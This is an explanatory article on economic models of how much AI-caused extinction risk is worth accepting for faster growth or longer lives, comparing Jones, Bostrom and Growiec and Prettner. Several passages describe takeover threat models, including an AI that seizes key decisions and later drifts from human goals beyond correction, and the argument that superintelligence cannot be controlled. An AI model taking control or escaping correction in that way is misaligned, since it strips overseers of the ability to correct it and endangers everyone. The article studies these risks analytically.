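# Does risk aversion favor slowing AI that could cause extinction or prevent other catastrophes?

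## The choice between two risky futures

Advanced artificial intelligence might cause human extinction, but it might also bring very fast economic growth, much longer lives and protection from pandemics and other dangers. Economists and philosophers have begun to ask how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for benefits of that size, and how the answer changes for someone who dislikes risk. Risk aversion, in its textbook sense, means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same average result. It therefore favors slowing or stopping AI only if that is the safer option. It may not be, because a world without the technology keeps every danger that the technology might have removed.

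In its simplest form, the choice is between deploying superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and forgoing or delaying it. If people deploy it, it kills everyone with probability a and works as they hoped with probability 1 − a. If they forgo or delay it, they go on living with disease, aging and other threats. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calls these "different risky trajectories". He emphasizes that without the AI, about 170,000 people die every day and humanity as a whole still faces some danger, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Bostrom treats deployment as a single launch to make the trade-off easier to see, though it would probably happen in many steps.

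### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. In 2024, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to private entities playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, an account by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, of a press event it held. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy think this comparison is too mild. The ordinary game, with one live round in a six-chamber revolver, carries about a 17% chance of death. They see AI development as the same game "with a live round in almost every chamber".

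Hunt and Yampolskiy want a pause because they conclude that the control problem has no solution. They argue that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and check the explanations. But current systems are black boxes, and people would need to be about as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict what it would do.

Hunt and Yampolskiy write that there is "no hurry" to develop AI. They assume that a pause would leave people no worse off, and they don't estimate how many lives it would lose. If they are right about control, the missing estimate hardly matters, because AI would almost certainly cause extinction and a pause would be better even if it lost many lives. But the estimate matters a great deal if the true risk is 5% or 20%.

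Bostrom rejects the comparison and proposes one with heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months without an operation, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much the patient values distant years compared with near ones, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available later.

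The surgery analogy makes the opposite assumption about the untreated path: the patient is dying, and no other cure is in sight. That is a fair description of every person now alive, provided that superintelligence really could halt aging and ordinary medicine will not do so first, but a poor one of humanity, which has outlived earlier generations by having children. Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist, and leaves future generations for other work. The analogy also makes consent look simpler than it is. A patient risks one life, whereas a few companies or governments could risk everybody's, which was much of Russell's complaint.

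### Expected utility and diminishing returns

Economists compare risky options by putting a value on each outcome and weighting it by its probability. Suppose a person can spend $50,000 a year for certain, or can toss a coin that will either cut this to $25,000 or raise it to $100,000. The coin toss averages $62,500, so anyone who cared only about the average would take it. Many people would not, and economists explain this with expected utility theory. In this theory, each level of consumption has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and the person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If utility is concave, meaning that each additional dollar adds less than the one before, then losing $25,000 can lower utility by more than gaining $50,000 would raise it.

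How strongly utility bends is a matter of degree. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard formula, constant relative risk aversion, in which c is consumption and γ (gamma) is curvature:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

"Relative" means that the person's attitude to a gamble depends on the percentages at stake, so a billionaire and a bus driver with the same γ respond the same way to a chance of halving or doubling their spending. At γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, the loss in utility from halving equals the gain from doubling, so the coin toss above is worth the same as a certain $50,000. At γ = 2 it is worth only a certain $40,000, so the person turns it down.

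The choice between those two values of γ seems to make only a modest difference in the coin toss, but it makes an enormous one when consumption multiplies many times over, as it might with advanced AI. The table starts with today's consumption, set at 1, and doubles it repeatedly.

| Consumption | Utility added by the last doubling, γ = 1 | Total added, γ = 1 | Utility added by the last doubling, γ = 2 | Total added, γ = 2 |
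|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 0.063 | 0.938 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 6.93 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of c adds the same amount, so utility grows without limit. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain never reaches 1, and the first doubling provides half of all the utility that more money could ever add. Utility is bounded for any γ above 1, meaning that u(c) stays below ū however large c becomes.

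The constant ū does not affect the coin toss, because it adds the same amount to both sides, but it matters once death is a possible outcome. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. This zero point is arbitrary, but given that choice, the utility of being alive must be positive for life to be better than death. When γ is above 1, the rest of the formula is negative, so ū must be large enough to make the total positive. The higher the total for a person's present life, the more utility that person would lose by dying.

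### The extinction cutoff

With death at zero, the decision comes down to one number. Deploying the AI is worth (1 − a) times the value of the future in which it succeeds. Refusing is worth whatever the future without AI is worth, dangers included. The evaluator is indifferent when the two are equal, at the probability

a* = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future if AI succeeds).

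This is the extinction cutoff, the highest probability of AI-caused extinction at which the evaluator would still deploy. For example, a* is 50% if success would make the future twice as valuable, and 20% if success would make it a quarter more valuable. Even for this second, fairly ordinary improvement, the formula gives a cutoff that may sound reckless, because it treats extinction as the loss of one future of known value and nothing worse.

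The rival analogies imply different values for the fraction in that formula. A dying patient's future without treatment is worth little, so the fraction is close to zero and a* approaches 100%. For a healthy person playing Russian roulette for a modest prize, the fraction is close to one and almost no risk is acceptable. Curvature matters because it limits how valuable success can be when success means extra consumption.

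Most of the dangers on the path without AI are present every year rather than concentrated in a single event, so they can be described by a hazard rate, the chance per year that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, written h, were 0.1% (an illustrative figure), the chance of extinction would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Under a constant hazard h, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−hT), and the expected time until the catastrophe is 1/h, here a thousand years. The same formulas apply to ordinary deaths. A death rate m of 2.5% a year corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, which is what Bostrom assumes for people alive today.

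AI could pose a continuing hazard too. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner include in their model an AI that shares human goals when it takes control but drifts away from them later, when nobody can correct it. The one-off probability *a* must then represent the total risk over time. If an AI catastrophe would leave survivors, Bostrom suggests replacing *a* with the expected share of the population that dies.

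### Current estimates of the risk

Estimates of a are opinions. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, there is no scientific method for determining the odds, and people who quote a probability of "doom" do not all mean extinction by it.

In the best-known survey, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, from October 2025, gives medians of 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings was used. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on how they were asked, gave at least a 10% chance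 to outcomes as bad as extinction.

An evaluator with a cutoff of 10% would deploy based on the median estimate but refuse based on the mean. Under expected utility, anyone who gives each researcher equal credence should use the mean, because the expected value of deploying falls linearly as *a* rises. A minority with very high estimates can therefore have a large effect on the decision, though the researchers may not deserve equal credence.

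The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a panel questioned in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The same experts would presumably give extinction a lower chance, since it is the most extreme such catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner cite a March 2026 average from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% from all causes, with about 3 percentage points of it due to AI. They warn that forecasters have little to lose by predicting survival, since nobody will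 be alive to collect points if they are wrong.

Prominent individuals disagree far more than these averages suggest. Growiec and Prettner reproduce a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI that runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The list puts Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Some insiders gave high numbers in the fall of 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as seeing "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers build AI as fast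 as they can. Christiano's figure cannot simply be read as a value of a, because it is for takeover on the fastest path, and people might survive a takeover.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. These answers add little evidence. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

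Most of the disagreement is over facts and mechanisms. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Calling extinction unacceptable still leaves open how large a chance of it is too large, which a* specifies. Two people could agree on the value of a and still make opposite choices.

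### Averse to what?

Unlike the money example, the choice over AI has no obvious safe option and involves more than one quantity to be cautious about. Caution about one can mean taking more risk with another. Someone who is risk-averse about consumption will see little point in risking a comfortable life to become a thousand times richer. In one version of his model, Bostrom applies the same formula to years of life. The possible gain is then centuries of survival, and the alternative is a path on which death within decades is close to certain.

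Other kinds of caution do not depend on diminishing returns. A person might give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants, treating, say, a 5% chance of extinction as if it were 15%. Or they might be especially averse to many people dying together. Each individual faces the same danger from a 10% chance that everyone dies as from the certain death of one person in ten, picked at random, yet many people would find the first much worse because it could leave nobody behind. Calling an evaluator "risk-averse" without specifying the kind of aversion does not determine a cutoff, or even whether it should be higher or lower than that of someone who is indifferent to risk.

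## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Jones built two models of how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In the first, they can run the AI for as long as they like, and each year of use carries some risk. In the second, they decide once whether to use it and face all the risk at that point. The results below count only gains in consumption. Jones also considers longer lives, which raise the acceptable risk a great deal.

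These numbers come from the 2023 working paper. The final version, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In the slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), the acceptable risk is still 33% for logarithmic utility, but "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3. The working paper gives about 2% for γ = 3 and between 4% and 5% for γ = 2, so the figure in the slides is either loosely rounded or a somewhat stricter result.

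### The value of a year of life

To compare extra consumption with a chance of death, Jones needs to measure both in the same units. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. This figure is scaled up from what people would pay to avoid small risks, so it isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die. For example, a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is valuing their life at $10 million. If a 40-year-old can expect 40 more years, each year is worth $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 per person per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

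In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)),

where u′(c) is marginal utility, the utility that one more dollar would add. Dividing u(c), the utility of living for a year, by u′(c) converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption.

This value rises as people get richer. An extra dollar then adds less to their lives, so it takes more dollars to make up for losing a year. How fast it rises depends on γ. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses the constant ū separately for each γ, so that v always starts at 6:

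- for γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c
- for γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1
- for γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5

All three evaluators place the same value on a year of life today, but their valuations diverge quickly as people get richer. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth 6.7 years of consumption with γ = 1, 13 with γ = 2 and 25.5 with γ = 3.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, the AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, five times the American average for the past 150 years. Jones chose such a high rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Each year the AI runs, it has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it.

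To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then consume e^(gT) times as much as today, forever. T is therefore better understood as how intensively people use the AI than as a number of calendar years. The evaluator chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Population size and the evaluator's discount rate would only multiply this expression by a constant, so neither affects the choice.

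Running the AI for slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is δ × u(c), the extra chance of extinction times the utility that people would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the utility of each extra dollar. It is worth continuing as long as the benefit is larger. Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) and by δ gives the stopping rule: run the AI until

v(c) = g/δ.

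For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 10% growth adds $4,000. If a year of life is worth six times consumption, or $240,000, then a 1% chance of losing it costs $2,400 and a 2% chance costs $4,800. The AI is therefore worth using at a 1% risk but not at a 2% risk.

At δ = 1%, people should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones's results for the three values of γ are very different:

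| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and 55-fold is roughly the gap between the United States and the world's poorest countries. The evaluator accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold gain. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when 7c − 1 = 10, after consumption has risen by only 57%. At 10% annual growth, that takes four and a half years, and the evaluator then turns the AI off.

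At δ = 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so none of the three evaluators would run the AI at all. For every γ, they would start only if the hazard were below 1.67% a year. Curvature determines how long they run it but not whether they start, because Jones has them all place the same value on a year of life today.

The one-in-three figure for logarithmic utility depends on the ratio of growth to danger. If the AI were half as dangerous, with an illustrative δ of 0.5%, the evaluator with logarithmic utility would run it for 140 years and accept a total extinction risk of 50%. At an illustrative δ of 0.1%, they would run it for 940 years and accept 61%. Making the AI safer leads this evaluator to accept a higher total risk because they use it for much longer. With γ = 2, the total risk would be 5.3% at δ = 0.5% and 2.6% at δ = 0.1%, and it would not exceed 5.4% at any δ. So the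 low tolerance for risk at γ = 2 doesn't depend on Jones's choice of 1%, although the high tolerance at γ = 1 does.

The first model leaves out any economic growth when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year and spread the danger over time. When utility was close to logarithmic, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, it fell to zero. It fell because the AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth rather than ten, and because extinction would destroy a future in which people were going to get richer anyway. The change made less difference when Houlden assumed faster growth from AI.

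### A single decision

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the beginning. People either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it. If they adopt it, everyone dies immediately with probability *a*; if they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year forever. If they never adopt it, consumption grows by 2% a year. The model gives a cutoff, a*, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for the faster growth, so Jones doesn't need to assume a level of danger. People can compare this cutoff with whatever estimate of the risk they find convincing.

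The evaluator adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and gives later dates less weight. In Jones's main case, the weight falls by 2% a year. One percentage point of this comes from discounting, after an allowance for births, and the other from an ordinary death rate m of 1%. If r stands for the combined rate and g for the growth rate, the value of the future with γ = 2 is

7/r − 1/(r + g).

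The first part is what the future would be worth if people were always at the ceiling of utility, which is 7 when γ = 2. The second part is the shortfall, which exists because consumption is finite and shrinks as consumption grows. The numbers are then easy to work out:

- Without AI, g is 2%, so the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325.
- With successful AI, g is 10%, so the future is worth 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

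The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Growing five times as fast forever makes the future only about 5% more valuable.

The table gives Jones's cutoffs for this case and for a singularity, which here means that the AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The row for γ = 1.5 is illustrative and uses the same formula and assumptions.

| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
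|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 (illustrative) | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 in the first row as a stand-in for logarithmic utility. The 35% in that row is close to the first model's 33% partly by luck, since the first model would have given 50% if its made-up hazard had been half as large, but Jones presents the match as confirmation. In both models, though, the figure falls steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

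Many economists would choose the value of γ in the intermediate row. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) gives about 1.5 as the value researchers measure in people, and Growiec and Prettner also call 1.5 empirically reasonable. The resulting cutoff of 10% falls between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median of 5% is slightly above the cutoff for γ = 2 and far above the cutoff for γ = 3.

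### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

It seems strange that infinite wealth would justify only a 7% risk when a mere 10% growth rate already justifies 5%. Jones derives a formula for the singularity that makes the reason clear. When AI has no effect on ordinary death rates,

a* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g/r),

where v is today's value of a year of life and g is the growth rate without AI. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g and r at 2%, the first fraction is 1/7 and the second is 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1/14, or 7.1%.

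The first fraction is the share of all possible utility that people don't have yet. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so that share is one-seventh. People would be risking six units to gain at most one, so they should accept no more than a one-in-seven chance of death, even if the economy would otherwise never grow again.

The second fraction accounts for the economic growth that would happen without the singularity. Growth of 2% a year steadily narrows the gap between people's utility and the ceiling. If the evaluator also discounts the future at 2% a year, this growth would provide half of the singularity's benefit without any risk from AI. With γ = 3, the two fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and their product is 2.6%.

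In the talk slides, Jones illustrates the idea by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who already live well would gain more from extra years to enjoy what they have.

Jones also told an interviewer that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR. This is roughly right if γ is 2 or more. With γ = 2, 10% growth provides two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption. It is far from right for logarithmic utility, where the cutoffs are about 35% for 10% growth and 100% for a singularity.

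The cutoff is 100% when γ is 1 or less because utility then has no ceiling, so infinite consumption has infinite utility. The future without AI has a finite value, so any chance of infinite consumption is worth more, and the evaluator should accept any risk of extinction short of 100%. With γ = 1.01, utility has a ceiling, but it is so high (106, compared with a utility of 6 today) that the cutoff is still 93%.

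Jones finds the 100% result unappealing and sees it as a reason to assume, as many economists do, that γ is above 1. But the result depends on infinite output, which Growiec and Prettner point out is physically impossible. If AI instead multiplied consumption by a million overnight and then left it constant, for example, the cutoff with logarithmic utility would be about 65%. For the cutoff to reach 90%, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷. So a person who accepts logarithmic utility would not have to accept near-certain extinction for a realistic gain, though they would still have to accept very high risks if the gain were enormous.

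### Made-up hazards and uncertain growth

The hazards of 1% and 2% in the first model are there to illustrate the trade-off, and Jones writes that they are "completely made up". But whether people should use the AI for decades or not at all depends on which hazard is chosen, and Jones thinks both are well within the range of uncertainty. The second model avoids this problem by not assuming a level of risk, so someone else still has to estimate it.

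The cutoff a* applies to AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Jones notes that the dangers and benefits of AI probably go together, because an AI that powerful could also kill everyone. Surveys usually ask about the risk from AI in general, which includes the possibility that AI never becomes so powerful, so their estimates can't be compared directly with a*. If someone gave a 5% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of AI powerful enough to cause it (both illustrative), the number to compare with a* would be 10%, the chance of extinction if AI does become that powerful.

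Ten percent growth may also be too much to expect soon. In later slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), simulated growth eventually explodes, but it accelerates slowly. Jones attributes this to "weak links", tasks that machines can't yet do and that hold back everything else. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. The large gains come only after machines take over nearly all such tasks.

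Slower growth lowers the cutoffs considerably. If successful AI raised growth to, say, 4% rather than 10%, the cutoff in the second model would be 12% for γ = 1.01, 2.5% for γ = 2 and 1% for γ = 3. Weak links might not delay the dangers in the same way. In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones warns that they may even bring the dangers forward, because damaging one link can disable a whole chain. A person with a powerful AI for writing software could hack a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy. If so, people would face much of the risk years before they received much of the benefit, whereas in both models everyone who survives receives the benefit promptly.

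### What extinction costs in the model

In both models, extinction counts only as lost utility. Jones adds no further loss for the end of human history or of the projects and traditions that would end with it. Future generations count, but discounting gives them little weight. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same welfare today. If welfare were constant, everything more than 200 years away would make up less than 2% of the discounted total.

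Jones accepts that a special aversion to everyone dying together could justify more caution. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator considers extinction twice as bad as the model does, and so subtracts the whole value of the future without AI a second time. The cutoff for 10% growth then falls from 35% to 21% with γ = 1.01, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. This effect is large, but the choice of γ matters more. An evaluator with near-logarithmic utility would need to consider extinction many times worse than the model does before their cutoff fell to 5%.

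Growiec and Prettner use the same kind of utility function but raise a more basic doubt about it. Economists normally estimate γ from everyday behavior, such as how people spread their spending over time. The models then use the same number to describe how willing humanity should be to risk its own existence. Growiec and Prettner see no obvious reason why the two should be related, and they call the subject "uncharted territory". Their doubt applies to both the 35% and the 1.9%. If the two are unrelated, a γ of 1.5 estimated from household spending would show how much people value becoming richer but would not fully capture what they think about extinction.

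Treating the choice as a one-off decision may also be wrong. harsimony asks what would happen to a society that applied such a cutoff at several turning points. Three separate one-in-three risks of extinction would leave it with about a 30% chance of survival. An evaluator who expected more gambles would have to consider them together, because surviving the first is worth less if the second is likely to be fatal. This matters most with logarithmic utility, because another 55-fold increase in consumption would be worth as much as the last. With γ = 2, the first success would provide most of the possible gains, leaving little reason to gamble again.

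### Who would be taking the risk

In both models, a single planner decides for everyone and gives everyone equal weight. harsimony calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if". Even with a planner, Jones's formulas imply that people with different incomes should want different decisions about AI.

With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI raised everyone's consumption by 10% a year, the first person would start using it at any hazard below 4%, but the second would refuse above about 0.8%. These figures are illustrative, but Jones also concludes that people in poorer countries might reasonably accept more danger than people in rich ones. They could not take that risk only for themselves, because extinction would kill people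 in rich countries too.

The formula is unreliable for the very poor. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should always be worth at least a year's consumption, since people must be alive to consume. The formula violates this rule when consumption is below about $11,400 a year. It can therefore suggest whether poverty raises or lowers the acceptable risk, but not how much risk is acceptable for most of the world's population, who would also be exposed to it.

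Growiec and Prettner expect that a handful of political leaders and chief executives will make the decision in practice, and judge from their public statements and careers that they have unusually little aversion to existential risk. Jones similarly worries in the SIEPR interview that entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. Jones also argues that AI companies don't take full account of the danger to everybody else, and has since written a separate paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

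In these models, the behavior of wealthy developers is hard to explain if they want only consumption. If γ were 2, an executive who consumed $4 million a year, 100 times the American average, would already be extremely close to maximum utility. That executive would accept at most about a 0.07% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption (an illustrative calculation with Jones's singularity formula). Growiec and Prettner note that several industry leaders have put the danger at 10% or more and continue to build. Their utility may be closer to logarithmic, in which case the same executive would accept a risk of up to about 26% for 10% growth. They may also care about things that consumption doesn't measure, such as scientific achievement, power or a longer life. Or they may believe that a competitor would take the gamble if they did not, so that by refusing they would lose the benefits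 without making anyone much safer.

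## Why models with bounded utility give such different limits

With 10% growth and γ = 2, Jones's cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9%. Growiec and Prettner use the same kind of utility function and assume that AI speeds up growth even more, yet their cutoff with γ = 2 is only about 0.001%. The gap comes from how far above death each model places the utility of an ordinary life today.

### Growth after a takeover

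Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that it would bring explosive growth only if it took over the important decisions, because growth would be limited by how fast people work if they had to approve every step. In their model, a planner who wants the best for humanity therefore compares two worlds. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. After a takeover, either everyone dies or, in the outcome they call "cornucopia", consumption grows as fast as computing power has grown in the past, by perhaps 20% to 30% a year.

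The cutoffs apply to the risk after a takeover, which can be much higher than the overall chance of doom. In one illustrative scenario, Growiec and Prettner give a 50% chance to each of four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they were right at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. The overall chance of doom is 19%, but the chance after a takeover is 75%. Another scenario matches a group of skilled forecasters' 0.38% estimate of the overall chance of doom. In that scenario, the chance of a takeover is 2%, and the chance of doom after a takeover is 19%.

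The planner adds up the utility of an average person over time. These are the results at a discount rate of 3% and with 30% growth from successful AI:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years after takeover |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years after takeover |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 the realistic value, so 0.28% is their main result. (One passage misprints it as 0.0028%.) In an earlier version of the paper, they considered 2 realistic, and the change loosened the limit more than 200-fold.

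The last column is for an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after a period of very fast growth. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept this AI if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is almost the same result as the 0.28% limit, because at a 3% discount rate, everything more than 196 years away makes up about 0.28% of the value of a future in which utility stays nearly constant. In both cases, the planner gives up 0.28% of that value in return for faster growth.

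As in Jones's model, the speed of growth matters little when utility has a ceiling. Raising AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year lifts the cutoff from 9% to 53% with logarithmic utility, but only from 0.11% to 0.30% with bounded utility (γ = 1.5). Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. This is true with logarithmic utility, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff for 30% growth from 45% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%, because a patient planner gives more weight to the distant future, when ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling anyway.

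### Where zero utility lies

The utility function in this model is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ),

or ln C when γ = 1. For γ above 1, this is Jones's formula with the constant ū fixed at 1/(γ − 1). Utility is zero at C = 1, so a person who consumes that amount is no better off than if they were dead. Growiec and Prettner interpret C = 1 as subsistence, the least that a person needs to survive. How good life is today then depends on how many times the subsistence level people now consume.

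Growiec and Prettner describe their starting point only as today's consumption, without giving a figure, but their results imply one. The rest of this calculation is illustrative. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff for 30% growth is

a* = (0.30 − 0.0175) / (0.03 × ln C + 0.30).

Their cutoff of 45.36% for logarithmic utility requires ln C to be 10.76, which makes C about 47,000. The same value reproduces their cutoffs for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. C looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would mean the model puts subsistence at one dollar a year.

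With this formula, a year of life is worth (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1) years of consumption, or ln C when γ = 1. The table shows the results for C = 47,000. Its last column keeps the same growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does.

| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
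|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The difference in the zero point of utility therefore explains slightly more than the whole gap at γ = 2. With the same zero point as Jones, the cutoff would be higher than 4.9%, because AI brings faster growth in this model.

A person with γ = 2 who consumes 47,000 times the subsistence level already has 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, so even infinite wealth would add almost nothing. In Jones's model, people with the same γ have only six-sevenths of the maximum, so they still have one-seventh left to gain.

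People don't behave as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption. At that rate, the life of someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left would be worth about $75 billion. They would pay roughly $70,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who valued their life at $10 million, the figure Jones's calculation is based on, would pay $10.

Changing the income at which utility is zero can greatly change the cutoffs, even when γ stays the same. In *Utility Growth and the VSL* (value of a statistical life), the economist Philip Trammell assumes for one calculation that life becomes worth living at $1,000 a year, around the global poverty line. If subsistence were $1,000 rather than $1, the cutoffs in Growiec and Prettner's model would be about 68% for γ = 1, 9% for γ = 1.5 and 1.2% for γ = 2. The last is a thousand times higher than with subsistence at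 $1, although the planner's attitude to every gamble over income is the same.

That is why studies of saving and investment can't determine a* by themselves. Trammell points out that behavior that doesn't risk anyone's life can't show how far people's utility is above that of death. Jones's zero is better founded because it rests on choices between money and safety, but it is still approximate. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million in 2024, which would make a year of life worth about 8.6 years of consumption and lower Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 3.5%.

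A planner might also value humanity's survival more than people value avoiding small risks to their own lives. But then it would be clearer to add an extra loss for extinction than to set utility to zero at a dollar a year, which makes the size of the extra loss depend on γ for no obvious reason.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, the planner would refuse transformative AI in nearly all cases unless it were "almost" completely safe. This conclusion depends on where they set zero utility. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a 16% risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after about 63 years instead of 196. The planner would still often refuse, because in six of the nine scenarios they use to illustrate expert opinion, at least 30% of takeovers lead to immediate extinction. They made up the component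 probabilities to match overall estimates, so the scenarios show what it would take to justify refusing, but aren't independent evidence that the risk is so high.

### Is γ really above 1?

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a rich enough future could justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner think values of 1 or more fit people best, and cite Robert Hall (1988), Raj Chetty (2006) and Fatih Guvenen (2006). Chetty's paper is about risk aversion, but Hall's and Guvenen's are about how readily people shift spending from one year to another, which the standard formula also uses γ to describe.

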